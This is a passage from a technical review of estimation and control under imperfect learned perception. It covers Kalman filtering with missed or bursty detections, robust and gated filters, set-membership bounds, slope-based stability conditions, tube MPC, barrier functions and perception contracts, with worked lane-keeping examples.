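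Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, asked how many measurements such a filter can lose. They had wireless sensor networks in mind, but a lost data packet and a missed detection have the same effect on the equations. If each measurement arrives with the same probability, independently of the others, the expected variance stays bounded only when that probability exceeds

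1 − 1/a².

Long gaps between images can make the expected variance diverge. A gap of n missed images multiplies the variance by about a²ⁿ, and its probability shrinks like (1 − arrival probability)ⁿ. The expected variance diverges if the variance grows faster than the probability shrinks. With a = 1.2, each miss multiplies the variance by 1.44, so the critical arrival probability is 1 − 1/1.44, or 31%. At an arrival probability of 40%, the growth factor times the probability of a miss is 1.44 × 0.6 = 0.86, and the expected variance is finite. At 25%, the product is 1.08, and the expected variance diverges. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a = −1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The estimation error grew dramatically when 30% of the measurements arrived, but not when 40% did.

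*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) points out that the threshold depends on which quantity is averaged. For the expected absolute error, a replaces a² in the same argument about gaps, which lowers the threshold to 17%. Someone worried about rare, very large errors might instead require the expected square of the variance to be finite, which raises the threshold to 52%. So below 31%, a filter's occasional excursions are large enough to dominate the mean squared error, but the filter doesn't suddenly fail at that rate.

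Sinopoli and colleagues could in general only find upper and lower bounds on the critical probability for systems with several state variables. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) later computed it under mild conditions in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. A car with ordinary handling does not amplify a lateral error exponentially, so its critical probability is zero. The theorem matters more for drones, unstable aircraft and balancing robots. But with a = 1.2 and 40 images a second, an error doubles in a tenth of a second, which is very fast even for these systems.

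The assumption that misses are independent is harder to defend for cameras. Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, replaced it with a two-state Markov chain, in which a gap ends at each step with recovery probability β. They looked at the variance at the end of each gap, where it peaks. In the scalar case, the expected peak is bounded if and only if

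a²(1 − β) < 1.

The probability that a gap begins doesn't appear in this condition. One new measurement brings the variance below a fixed limit no matter how long the gap was, so it starts every gap below that limit, and only the length of the gap matters.

This changes the conclusion about the earlier example of a map that detects the lane in 90% of images but has only a 5% chance of recovery per image. With a = 1.2, the 90% detection rate is far above the critical 31%, but the condition for bursts gives 1.44 × 0.95 = 1.37, which exceeds 1, so the expected peak variance is infinite. To keep it finite, the map would need a recovery probability above 31%, or an average gap of less than about 3.3 images. Huang and Dey give an example with a = 1.4, where β must exceed 49%. In a run of 100 steps with β = 60%, the variance stayed below 50 times the variance of a single measurement's noise, but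 with β = 32% it rose to hundreds of times that level.

When the state has several variables, the frequency of gaps also matters, because the filter may need several measurements in a row to reconstruct the whole state. *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* (2014) shows that, for a given recovery probability, the expected covariance is unbounded when the failure probability exceeds a critical value.

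These results all concern gaps that the filter can detect. If the map instead outputs the neighbouring lane line during the same second, the filter receives a measurement and corrects its estimate towards the wrong line.

### Designing the controller for both kinds of error

In driving simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, short gaps did much less harm than long ones, and a controller can account for gap length directly. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* models missed detections as a continuous-time Markov chain and adds Gaussian measurement noise. Its controller multiplies the latest measurement by a gain matrix, without a Kalman filter, and uses one matrix for normal operation and another for gaps.

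The stability condition uses a weighted sum of squared deviations from the desired state, with different weights in each mode. In both modes, this sum must fall on average, accounting for the chance of switching to the other mode and its weights. A system that is uncontrollable during gaps can still meet this condition if the gaps are short enough and the controller corrects the accumulated deviation between them. Meeting the condition bounds the expected squared deviation, which is weaker than a guarantee against collisions because individual deviations can still be large.

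The test was adaptive cruise control behind another vehicle. The distance measurement dropped out for a quarter of a second at a time on average, leaving the controller to react only to a noisy measurement of relative speed. When dropouts took up 11% of the time, the new controller and three common alternatives all kept the system stable. When they took up 43% and the vehicle ahead kept changing speed, only the new controller did, and the alternatives had collisions after about 4 and 7 seconds.

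This comparison favours the new method because the simulator produced the kinds of error that the design assumed, Markov gaps and Gaussian noise. The paper lists its assumptions of known rates and a known noise covariance as limitations, and it leaves out bias. The simulated noise was also independent over time, so the comparison does not test a camera that is consistently wrong for a second.

### Accuracy in training against robustness afterwards

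In practice the noise covariance R comes from test data, and the car may later drive in weather those data did not cover. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that tuning a filter tightly to the test data makes it more sensitive to increases in R. The paper considers linear filters with a constant gain and compares their mean squared estimation error under the original noise with their sensitivity, the rate at which that error rises as R rises. The lowest achievable sensitivity falls strictly as the permitted error grows. The Kalman filter is the most accurate and, among the filters that achieve the best tradeoff, the most sensitive. At the other extreme, a filter with zero gain ignores the camera, so camera noise does not affect its error.

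In the scalar example, the camera's errors contribute R × L/(2 − L) to the variance of the estimate. This contribution grows with the gain L, so any reduction of the gain below 0.3 makes the estimate more robust to larger camera errors but less accurate in clear weather. Halving the gain to 0.15 raises the estimate's standard deviation in clear weather from 5.5 to 6.4 centimetres. If rain triples the camera's errors to 30 centimetres, the estimate's standard deviation is 10.3 centimetres with a gain of 0.15 and 13.1 centimetres with a gain of 0.3.

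Rearranging Al Makdah and colleagues' formula for the best compromise shows that the robust filter is an ordinary Kalman filter computed with a larger R, equal to the measured covariance plus a constant in every direction. The constant is γ, the total size of the increase the filter protects against. The standard equations give the gain of 0.15 for camera errors of 22 centimetres instead of 10.

The theorem assumes a system that is stable without control, known matrices A, C and Q, noise that is Gaussian and independent over time, and a small change that affects only R. Al Makdah and colleagues extend it to most unstable systems, but they rely on simulation for those with eigenvalues of size exactly 1, such as the wandering car. In one test, a vehicle followed a set path while the variance of its position measurements rose from 0.1 to 2.5 square metres. The Kalman filter gave better tracking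 before the change and the robust filter after it. This is not very surprising, because the robust filter they chose equals a Kalman filter designed for a variance of about 3.4, which made it close to optimal for the changed conditions.

They also applied six filters to non-Gaussian perception errors from CARLA in clear and rainy weather. The most accurate filter in clear weather again lost the largest share of its accuracy in rain. They see this as a sign that the trade-off does not depend on the error distribution. The proof supports them because it uses only the error covariance equation, which holds for any zero-mean noise with the stated covariances and independence. Biased or correlated errors would invalidate that equation.

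The Kalman filter remains the best linear estimator when errors are not Gaussian, because the mean squared error of any linear filter depends only on the means and covariances of the noise. But nonlinear methods can then do much better. For example, if measurements of a constant have Student-t errors with three degrees of freedom, the plain average, which is the best linear estimate, needs about twice as many measurements as the best nonlinear estimate to be equally accurate. If only the variance is known, errors beyond three standard deviations could occur in up to 11% of cases, by Chebyshev's inequality, compared with 0.27% for a Gaussian.

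### Gates and how they lock out the truth

The simplest protection against outliers is innovation gating, in which the filter ignores any measurement whose innovation exceeds a limit, often three standard deviations. In the example, the standard deviation of the innovation is √(M + R), or 12 centimetres, so the limit is 36 centimetres and the 1-metre outlier has no effect. With Gaussian errors, the gate discards only one good measurement in 370.

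The innovation gate misses persistent errors that are small or grow slowly. A bias of 10 centimetres is well inside the gate and enters the estimate in full. An error that grows slowly can become arbitrarily large without being rejected. Suppose that the map begins to follow a diverging line, such as the edge of an exit lane, and its error grows by 2 centimetres per image. The estimate lags behind the measurements, but the innovation settles at 6.7 centimetres, which is too small for the gate to reject. After 52 images, or 1.3 seconds, the estimate is wrong by a metre.

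When the map detects the right line again, its measurements are correct, but each differs from the prediction by a metre, so the gate rejects them all. Meanwhile, the controller steers the estimated offset to zero, which keeps the real car a metre from the lane centre.

How long this lock-out lasts depends on whether the gate widens. If the filter treats a rejected measurement as a missing one, its variance grows by Q each time and the gate widens. Ignoring noise, the gate admits a correct measurement at the 77th image, after almost two seconds and 38 metres of road. By then the gain has risen to 0.91, so the estimate jumps by 91 centimetres, and the steering may jump with it. If the gate has a fixed width, the lock-out lasts until the car drifts back within range of the estimate. Filters with precomputed gains have a fixed gate. The hard-threshold filter that Duran-Martin and colleagues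 tested does too, because it divides the innovation by the standard deviation of the measurement noise alone, which does not grow.

In their simulations of an object moving in a plane, 5% of the measurements were twice the true coordinates. The hard-threshold filter tracked the object well in the example shown, but its errors over 500 runs were heavy-tailed. Lock-out is one possible cause, since it would produce a few very bad runs among many good ones.

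A common remedy is to reset the filter after, say, ten rejections in a row if the rejected measurements agree with each other. This ends the lock-out in a quarter of a second, but it also admits any wrong measurement that lasts for ten images. A map that has locked on to the neighbouring line, for example, produces measurements that agree closely with each other. The disagreement between the camera and the filter's estimate doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

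### Reducing the weight of large errors

Other robust filters keep every measurement but limit its effect. Huber-type methods penalise small residuals by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size. Yang and Boyd apply this idea through a small change to the Kalman filter, capping the size of the innovation before multiplying it by the gain. With a cap of 20 centimetres, the 1-metre outlier moves the estimate by 0.3 × 20 = 6 centimetres instead of 30. A 100-metre outlier would also move it by 6 centimetres.

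A sudden gust that moves the car produces the same large innovation as a camera error. Yang and Boyd therefore add a second pass, in which the filter also limits the influence of its own prediction so that it can follow abrupt movements. They recommend trying different limits on recorded data and keeping those that best predict the next measurement. This is sensible when errors are isolated, but when errors persist it favours limits that let the filter follow them, because such a filter predicts the next wrong measurement well. The method also keeps the standard equations for the covariance P, so P still does not respond to bad data.

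Duran-Martin and colleagues instead raise the assumed noise variance for the measurement in question. One of their versions replaces R by

R × (1 + ν²/(c²R)),

where ν is the innovation and c sets how tolerant the filter is. With c = 2, an innovation of 1 metre raises R to 26 times its value, and the estimate moves by only 1.6 centimetres. For larger outliers the effect shrinks towards zero. Because the altered R also goes into the equation for P, the computed covariance now grows when the filter distrusts its data.

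In their comparison of several filters on the tracking task, this one was more accurate than the standard Kalman filter and took about the same time to run. Part of its advantage came from the test setup. In one setting, the measurement noise had a Student-t distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, whose variance is 201 times its squared scale, but the Kalman filter used the squared scale as its R. The Kalman filter's errors therefore came from a wrong covariance as well as from heavy tails. The outliers were also independent from step to step.

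Student-t filters model heavy tails directly, but different forms of them treat an outlier in nearly opposite ways. If only the measurement noise has a Student-t distribution, an approximate calculation gives much the same weighting as the formula above. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10 centimetres, the 1-metre outlier moves the estimate by about 2 centimetres. *Robust Student's t based Stochastic Cubature Filter for Nonlinear Systems* (2017) instead assumes that the state and the measurement jointly follow a Student-t distribution. The best estimate is then linear in the measurement, as in the Gaussian case, so at a gain of 0.3 the outlier still moves it by 30 centimetres. Unlike in the Gaussian case, the computed variance grows about eighteenfold, so the next correct measurement removes most of the shift. The larger variance also makes a persistent error enter the estimate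 faster than in an ordinary Kalman filter.

The degrees of freedom of a Student-t noise model are hard to choose. *Robust Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing Using Student's t Distribution* (2017) warns against simply swapping Gaussian for Student-t noise, and shows that samples near the centre could come from either distribution. According to *A Covariance Adaptive Student's t Based Kalman Filter* (2023), fixed parameters that help with heavy tails can make a filter less accurate on the roughly Gaussian errors that make up most of the data.

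The table compares the methods on the scalar example, ignoring ordinary noise. The last column applies both to a persistent camera error of 1 metre and to correct measurements that return after the estimate has drifted by 1 metre.

| Filter | Shift from a single 1 m error | Images until the estimate has closed 90% of a lasting 1 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| standard Kalman filter | 30 cm | 7 |
| innovation limited to 20 cm | 6 cm | 16 |
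| noise variance raised, c = 2 | 1.6 cm | 18 |
| gate that widens after rejections | 0 | 77 |
| gate of fixed width | 0 | no definite time |

A long time in the last column is good if the camera is wrong but bad if the estimate is wrong. For a car with a single camera, limiting the innovation or raising the noise variance seems better, because both methods remove most of an isolated error and still recover from drift in less than half a second. Neither gives much protection against an error that lasts a second.

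### Covariances that depend on the image

A perception network can also output a variance for each of its estimates. Training does this by minimising the average of

ln R(z) + e²/R(z)

over labelled images, where R(z) is the predicted variance for image z and e is the actual error. The sum is smallest when R(z) equals the mean squared error over images that look like z. The filter then uses R(z) in place of the constant R.

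Suppose the camera from the earlier fog example, with errors of 2 centimetres in clear weather and 20 in fog, tracks the same wandering car. A filter with one R for all weather uses a gain of 0.42. In fog, its estimate has a standard deviation of 10.6 centimetres, but the filter computes 4.3. With the right R for each condition, the gain is 0.80 in clear weather and 0.16 in fog. The standard deviation in fog falls to 8.1 centimetres, which the filter now computes correctly, and in clear weather it falls from 2.8 to 1.8. Al Makdah and colleagues' trade-off does not rule out this improvement in both conditions, because their theorem covers only filters with a constant gain.

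A learned covariance helps only if the network predicts a large variance for bad images. If it detects the wrong line in a sharp, sunny image, R(z) is small, and with a gain of 0.80 a 1-metre error moves the estimate by 80 centimetres, almost twice as far as with the constant gain. A learned covariance therefore needs one of the outlier protections as well. It also does not help with persistent errors, because a variance for each image contains no information about correlation between images, so the filter still treats 40 foggy images as 40 independent measurements.

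The standard way to handle correlated errors is to model the perception error as an additional state variable that changes slowly, for example as e(k+1) = 0.9e(k) plus independent noise, and to let the filter estimate it along with the offset. In the earlier example with autocorrelated errors, this lowers the actual standard deviation of the estimate only from 9.5 to 8.7 centimetres. The larger benefit is that the standard deviation computed by the filter rises from 5.5 to 8.7 centimetres and so matches the actual one. The method fails for a constant error, because a single position sensor cannot distinguish it from a real offset. Separating the two requires a second sensor with different faults. Without one, an engineer can at most bound the size of the bias, and a set-membership observer represents such a bound better than a covariance does.

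## What robust control guarantees when errors are bounded, and how the bound fails

Suppose an engineer knows only that the camera's error never exceeds 10 centimetres. Set-membership estimation assumes nothing more about the error. At each step, it computes the set of all states consistent with that bound and the measurements so far, without ranking them by likelihood.

For the car's lateral offset, this set is an interval. With each image, the estimator first widens the interval by the greatest distance the car can have moved sideways since the last image, then removes every offset that differs from the new measurement by more than 10 centimetres. If the widened interval runs from −10 to 20 centimetres and the camera reports 25, the measurement allows offsets from 15 to 35, so only those from 15 to 20 remain. As long as the bounds hold, the interval contains the true offset, even if the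 camera has a constant bias. If the car stands still and the camera always reads 10 centimetres too high, the measurements never narrow the interval to less than 20 centimetres, whereas a Kalman filter for a stationary car would report an ever smaller variance.

During missed detections, the worst-case interval only widens, and it does so quickly. If the car wanders by at most 3.6 centimetres per image, a gap of one second (40 images) adds 144 centimetres on each side. The Kalman filter from the earlier example, which assumed random wandering with a standard deviation of 3.6 centimetres per image, would give a standard deviation of only 23 centimetres after the same gap. Its figure is smaller because random movements partly cancel, while the worst case is that they all go the same way.

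### A bound that grows with distance from the training data

A single error bound for every position describes a neural network poorly, because the network's errors tend to grow as the car moves away from the positions in its training data. In a feedback loop, larger errors can then push the car even further away. Dean and colleagues worked out when this process must stop by combining one inequality about the network with one about the controller.

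The first uses a slope bound S, a limit on how fast the perception error can grow with distance from a training point. Let R₀ be the largest error at the training points themselves, D the car's greatest distance from the training data during a drive, and E the greatest perception error. Then

E ≤ R₀ + S × D.

The second uses the error gain G. Let N be the nominal deviation, the greatest distance from the training data that the car would reach with perfect perception. N is rarely zero, because gusts and bends move the car and its route may differ from the one in the training data. Perception errors add at most G × E to it:

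D ≤ N + G × E.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives E ≤ R₀ + SN + SG × E. If SG is less than 1, this rearranges to

E ≤ (SN + R₀)/(1 − SG),

and the same steps give D ≤ (N + GR₀)/(1 − SG). The paper prints the numerator of the error bound as N + R₀, but its own inequalities lead to SN + R₀. For S below 1, the printed formula is true but too pessimistic. For S above 1 it can give a bound smaller than the proof supports.

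If S = 0.2, the error can grow by 20 centimetres per metre. With R₀ = 0.05 metres, N = 0.3 metres and a gain of 2, the error is at most (0.06 + 0.05)/0.6 ≈ 0.18 metres. The printed formula would give 0.58 metres.

| Error gain G | Perception error at most | Distance from the data at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 m | 0.44 m |
| 2 | 0.18 m | 0.67 m |
| 2.8 | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| 4 | 0.55 m | 2.50 m |
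| 5 | no bound | no bound |

At a gain of 5, the product SG reaches 1. A metre of distance can then add 20 centimetres of error, which can add another metre of distance, so the two inequalities no longer bound the error.

The guarantee usually runs out before that point, because S describes the error only within some radius r of the training data. The bound on D must not exceed r, which means that

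G ≤ (1 − N/r)/(S + R₀/r).

With r = 1 metre, the largest permitted gain is 2.8.

The size of the error and the car's distance from the data depend on each other, but the reasoning is not circular, because the controller needs at least one step to react. The car's position at step k therefore depends only on errors up to step k − 1. Suppose the gain is 2 and the car has so far stayed within 0.67 metres of the data. Its errors were then at most 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.18 metres, so at the next step it can be at most 0.3 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.67 metres from the data. The same argument applies to every later step.

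A slope bound cannot accommodate one of the worst errors of lane detectors, switching to the wrong line. If the map switches to a line 4 metres away when the car is half a metre from the nearest training point, S must be about 8, so G must be below 1/8. But no stabilizing controller for the simplified car, which moves sideways by a fraction K of the measured offset, has G below 1. Denser training data help only if they prevent the switch. If the switch still happens 10 centimetres from a training point, S rises to about 40.

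The condition sets an upper limit on G, which Dean and colleagues impose through system level synthesis. This method optimizes how the closed loop responds to disturbances and errors, then derives the controller that produces those responses. The limit is then a convex constraint, which standard software can handle. But the designer cannot make the loop's responses to disturbances and to perception errors both arbitrarily small, because they depend on each other. A controller that relies less on the camera also corrects real displacements less, which increases N. If the perception map is poor and the route is demanding, there may be no controller that meets the condition.

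### When a weaker condition would not be enough

Dean and colleagues asked whether they could relax the condition, since robust control is often considered too cautious, and found a class of systems for which they could not. In these systems, a constant error is the worst error of a given size, and the controller tries to hold the system at a training point where the map is exact. For each of these systems, some error function with slope 1/G prevents the system from returning to its target.

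The stripped-down car with K = 0.2 has this property and shows what such an error looks like. Suppose that the map understates every offset by a fraction S, so that e = −S × d. The offset then follows

d(k+1) = [1 − 0.2(1 − S)] × d(k).

With perfect perception, the offset shrinks by 20% per image, and with S = 0.5 it shrinks by 10%. With S = 1, the map outputs zero everywhere, so the car stays at its current offset. G is 1 for this controller, so the failure occurs exactly when SG reaches 1. With S = 1.2, the offset doubles about every 18 images.

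The paper's example is a mass with a position and a speed, controlled by the standard combination of a Kalman filter and linear feedback. The perception error is zero at the target and grows in proportion to the distance from it. This error makes the system unstable, even though the controller is optimal for Gaussian noise.

The result concerns the worst error function with a given slope. If the map instead overstated every offset, with e = +S × d, the stripped-down car would remain stable up to S = 9. A loop that violates the condition may therefore be safe with its actual perception map, but the slope bound alone is not enough to prove it.

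### The test in simulation

Dean and colleagues tested their controller on images of a blurred white circle and on dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases the controller had to make a point mass follow a repeating course in two dimensions, which is easier than controlling a car. They used two perception maps for the CARLA images. One was a network with a single convolutional layer, trained on about 30,000 images. The other was a simplified version of ORB-SLAM, a program that locates a camera by matching visual features. This version compared each image with about 200 stored images taken from known positions.

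The experiments first measured how the errors grew with distance from the training data. They then compared controllers that respected the limit on G with two that ignored it, a standard Kalman design and an L1 design for errors of bounded size. Over 200 runs, the controllers with the limit kept the system near the training data, while the others drove it away until perception failed. The L1 controller failed even though it was designed for worst-case errors, because it treated the size of those errors as fixed when they grew with the system's deviation.

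The experiment supports the mechanism better than the guarantee. The results are medians and quartiles, which may not show a few runs that went badly. Dean and colleagues estimated S from samples, which can miss the steepest part of the error function. Feature matching can also fail abruptly, which would violate the slope bound. They infer that this did not happen near the data only from the system's safe behaviour.

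### A bounded set on a real robot

In *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*, Niknejad, Sankar and colleagues assume that errors stay within a bounded set, rather than that they are Gaussian, and test their controller on a robot. The controller uses model predictive control, which plans the next several actions, carries out the first and then plans again. The plan ignores errors, so the method surrounds the planned path with a tube that should contain the real path, and keeps the plan at least the tube's width from every limit.

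The width is the sum of the greatest estimation error and the greatest distance between the estimate and the plan. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 4-metre lane can move 1.1 metres from the centre before a wheel reaches the line. If the error and the distance are at most 0.2 and 0.3 metres, the plan has to stay within 0.6 metres of the centre.

The estimator has the form of a Kalman filter with a constant gain, but Niknejad and colleagues calculate the gain differently. They choose it so that an estimation error that starts in a given set never leaves that set, provided that every perception error lies in a second set. The perception errors may be correlated, and they may be biased, because their set need not be centred on zero. The sets are constrained zonotopes, a kind of polytope that can be added and transformed with little computation.

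The robot drove around a 2-by-2-metre area under an overhead camera. Software turned each image into a white square on a black background, which made perception much easier than on a road. A neural network trained on 3,000 of these images and tested on 200 estimated the robot's position. The resulting noise set extended 4.9 centimetres from its centre in one direction and 6.7 centimetres in the other. In the experiment, the total control cost, which combines distance from the target and control effort, was 9,020 for the robust controller and 12,320 for a controller based on Gaussian noise, a reduction of 27%.

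We can learn little about the two noise models from this improvement. The paper gives one cost per controller, so we cannot tell how much it varies between runs. The Gaussian controller also did not use the measured variance of the perception errors. Its gains came from weights set by hand, which imply an estimator gain of 0.999, while the robust estimator has gains of 0.982 and 0.988. Both estimators therefore take the position almost entirely from the latest image, and would make nearly the same estimation errors if they received the same images. Niknejad and colleagues say that the behaviour of the Gaussian design depends strongly on the choice of weights.

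### How often errors leave the set

The guarantee requires every perception error to lie in the declared set, but Niknejad and colleagues fitted the robot's set to 95% of the measured errors, which left one in 20 outside it. The controller plans 12 steps ahead. If violations were independent and as frequent in operation as in the measured data, the chance of at least one violation in those 12 steps would be 46%.

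The mismatch is larger in their simulation of the estimator alone. The simulated sensor has a bias of 0.5 plus Laplace noise, and the declared set runs from 0 to 1. Laplace noise is unbounded, so no bounded set can contain all of the errors. This set extends only one standard deviation on each side of the bias, so an error falls outside it with probability exp(−√2), or 24%. That means about 24 violations in the 100 simulated steps.

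The robust estimate nevertheless stayed bounded, and the Kalman filter did worse. But the simulated system is a very easy test, because its estimation errors shrink by 10% per step even without measurements. The Kalman filter also used the correct variance but did not model the bias. The simulation therefore shows that an unmodelled bias harms a Kalman filter, but not that a bounded set describes heavy-tailed noise.

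### What happens after a violation

When an error exceeds its bound, a set-membership estimator can end up with an empty set. Suppose the true offset is 0, the interval runs from −10 to 20 centimetres, and the camera reports 60. The measurement allows offsets from 50 to 70, none of which are in the interval. An empty set proves that some assumption is false, but not which one. The camera's latest error may have exceeded the bound, or an earlier error may have done so and moved the interval to the wrong place.

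A smaller violation of the bound can do more harm. If the camera reports 28 centimetres, the measurement allows offsets from 18 to 38, and the estimator keeps only those from 18 to 20. This interval excludes the true offset but is only 2 centimetres wide, so the estimator looks more precise than before. If the next image correctly reports 0, the measurement allows −10 to 10. The old interval, widened by 3.6 centimetres on each side, does not overlap this range, so a correct measurement leaves the set empty. An estimator that then rejects the newest measurement keeps the wrong interval, much as a gated filter can keep a wrong estimate by rejecting correct measurements.

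The estimator of Niknejad and colleagues computes the set of possible estimation errors in advance, so the set is never empty. The estimator also does not detect when the true error falls outside the set. After a large error, the car's real path can lie outside the tube, and a plan that stays half a metre from the lane edge no longer ensures that the car does. The planner may also find no plan that starts close enough to the new estimate, and the car then needs an emergency action that the proof does not cover. The proofs of Dean and colleagues and of Niknejad and colleagues also do not cover missed detections, because they assume a measurement at every step.

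The car can stay under control even when the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the stripped-down car has K = 0.2 and the earlier values of S, R₀ and N, and the slope bound holds within 1 metre of the training data. Normally the car stays within 0.44 metres. A measurement error in a single image would have to exceed 2.95 metres to push it beyond the 1-metre radius, because the controller acts on only a fifth of the error. A lasting error would have to exceed only 0.7 metres. Beyond the radius, the map's error has no bound, so the car may not return.

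The robot's sets are also somewhat larger than the declared bounds require. The set for its estimation error extends 10 centimetres in each direction, but perception errors within those bounds could produce only 5 centimetres in one direction and 7 in the other. With the published gains, both parts of the tube would remain valid for perception errors of up to about 10 centimetres. The 5% of errors outside the declared set therefore matter only if some of them exceed that limit.

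### When the bound is too wide

An engineer could avoid violations by assuming a larger error set, but a large enough set makes safe control impossible. Suppose the set includes errors of 4 metres because the map occasionally detects the neighbouring line. The stripped-down car has an error gain of at least 1, so an adversary choosing errors of that size could move it at least 4 metres sideways. Likewise, no uniform error bound above 1.1 metres can guarantee that this car stays in its lane.

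The published figures for the robot have the same conflict on a smaller scale. The estimate may differ from the plan by up to 0.2 metres in each direction, and the feedback gain is 3.25. Correcting the largest deviation could require an input of 3.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.30, but the limit is 1, so no input is left for the plan. The robot's starting position, at 0.75 metres in both coordinates, also lies outside the ±0.7 metres that remain for the plan after subtracting the tube. On these figures, the planning problem has no solution. Since the robot did drive, the software presumably used other values or did not enforce all the limits, so the experiment cannot count as a test of the guarantee.

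Smaller sets would solve part of the problem. The declared perception errors require a tube only about half to three quarters as wide, depending on the direction. The largest correction would then be 0.78, leaving 22% of the input range for the plan. But the tube would lose the slack that absorbs errors beyond the declared set, and keeping any of that slack would leave less of the input range for the plan.

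### Barrier functions and the error a controller can tolerate

Restricting the controller only when the system approaches a limit wastes less of that freedom. A control barrier function measures how far the system is from danger, and the controller may reduce this distance only at a limited rate. For example, a rule could cap the car's speed towards the lane edge, in metres per second, at the remaining distance in metres. With an edge at 1.1 metres and an offset of 0.8 metres, the car could move outwards at up to 0.3 metres per second.

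The rule needs the true offset, but the controller has only a measurement. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tighten the condition by an amount that depends on the possible measurement error. If the measured offset is 0.8 metres and may be wrong by 0.2, the remaining distance may be only 0.1 metres, so the outward speed limit falls to 0.1 metres per second. If the measurement may be wrong by 0.4 metres, the car has to move back towards the centre. Near the middle of the lane, the car can still move in either direction with the same errors.

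The error bound has to come from an analysis of the perception map, not from the method itself. An engineer can also work backwards from the safety condition to find the largest tolerable error. In the lane example this is again 1.1 metres, because with a larger error the car could be at either edge, and no sideways speed would be safe for both. The paper uses the condition this way to quantify the error a learned map may make and to guide the collection of training data. It demonstrates the approach on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance.

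### Bounds fitted to measured errors

A bound that varies with position also lets the controller choose a route where perception is good. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026) build such a bound in *VISION-SLS*. A pretrained vision network turns the image into a long list of features. A second network compresses these into a few numbers and is trained to make them match a linear function of the state. The remaining mismatch is treated as the perception error, and a polynomial b(x) fitted to calibration images bounds its size at each state x.

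The fit determines how trustworthy the bound is. If rᵢ is the measured mismatch at state xᵢ, the fitting procedure minimises

Σ b(xᵢ) + μ Σ sᵢ, with b(xᵢ) ≥ rᵢ − sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0,

plus a term that keeps the polynomial's coefficients small. The slack sᵢ is the amount by which a measured mismatch may exceed the bound, and μ is the price of that excess. Without the extra term and with a constant b, raising the bound pays off only while more than a share 1/μ of the images lies above it. With μ = 20, about 5% of the calibration images can therefore remain outside. Such a b is closer to a quantile of the errors than to their maximum.

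Leeman and colleagues checked the bound at 500 random states of a simulated car in a parking lot. It held at 91.4% of the states with 50 calibration images and at 99% with 500. Using 1,500 images brought no further improvement. A plan for the car has 30 steps, so even at 99%, a plan would have a 26% chance of at least one violation if violations were independent.

The car had to reach its goal without hitting parked vehicles, while an almost opaque patch hid part of the scene from an overhead camera. The fitted error bound was larger under the patch, and the controller planned a route around it. The controller violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 runs. A controller that planned as if perception were perfect violated constraints in 6.5% of runs, and one that sought better views but kept no safety margin did so in 56%.

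The method is much safer than these alternatives, but it still violated constraints in about 12 runs, even though its theorem guarantees no violations. At least one assumption must have failed in those runs, most likely the fitted bound. On a simulated quadrotor, neither the new method nor the controller that assumed perfect perception violated any constraint, so the new method's advantage there was a narrower tube. A real wheeled robot completed three runs safely, too few to estimate a failure rate.

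Leeman and colleagues say that the bound is most reliable near the conditions of the calibration images, and that a new environment requires refitting the bound but not a new network. They mention conformal prediction as one way to attach a stated probability to such a bound. Other methods give rigorous bounds, but they say these often force the controller to keep excessive margins.

### Contracts derived from the safety requirement

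Another approach starts with the errors that the controller can tolerate and checks whether the perception map stays within them. Astorga, Hsieh, Madhusudan and Mitra introduced perception contracts to do this in 2023. A contract assigns a set of outputs to each state. The set must contain the map's actual output and, as Miao and colleagues explain, be tight enough to keep the closed loop in a safe region.

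For the stripped-down car with K = 0.2, the next offset is d − 0.2y, where y is the map's output. To keep the car safe, this offset must stay between −1.1 and 1.1 metres. At the centre, any output between −5.5 and 5.5 metres is safe. At d = 1.1, the output must lie between 0 and 11 metres, so it can be almost 10 metres too high but no more than 1.1 metres too low. The faulty map in the earlier example gave −0.1 metres at this position, which broke the contract. A uniform error bound would have to be 1.1 metres everywhere, because it applies equally to harmless and harmful errors.

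An engineer can work out the tolerable outputs without images, but needs images to check that the map produces only those outputs. Researchers have constructed contracts from data for lane keeping and, in work such as *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), for aircraft that land by camera. If the contract holds, the car provably stays in its lane. But a finite set of images can't by itself show that the contract holds at positions or in weather missing from the set.

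A bound needs no sampling if the images can be described exactly. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, split a simulated scene into its moving parts and describe how each part shifts or rotates as the state changes. From a range of states, they calculate limits on the value of every pixel, then on the network's output and finally on the next state. These limits hold for every state in the range, including those that no test image shows. They applied the method to three standard control problems with simple graphics, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For a real road, nobody can write down the function q that turns the state into an image, so a bound on the perception error has to rely on labelled images and on assumptions about how the error behaves between them.

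## How much data a uniform error bound needs

Only an assumption about smoothness limits a perception map's error between labelled images. A uniform error bound therefore needs labelled images close to every state in the region. The number of images needed depends mainly on how many quantities determine what the camera sees. Dean and Recht calculated this number for one simple kind of perception map. They begin with the earlier example of an unstable system that goes out of control because of an error at a single point.

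### One wrong point

The system has a single state and follows x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k), with a greater than 1. Its perception map is exact between −r and r, except at one point, where it outputs zero. It also outputs zero everywhere outside the interval. Let a = 1.2 and r = 1 metre, put the faulty point at 0.5 metres, and let the controller be

u(k) = 0.8 × target(k) − output(k).

With perfect perception, the controller closes 80% of the distance to a constant target at each step. The following targets all lie inside the interval, but the controller fails on them.

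| Step | Target | True position | Output of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 m | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 m | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.2 m | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.44 m | 0 |

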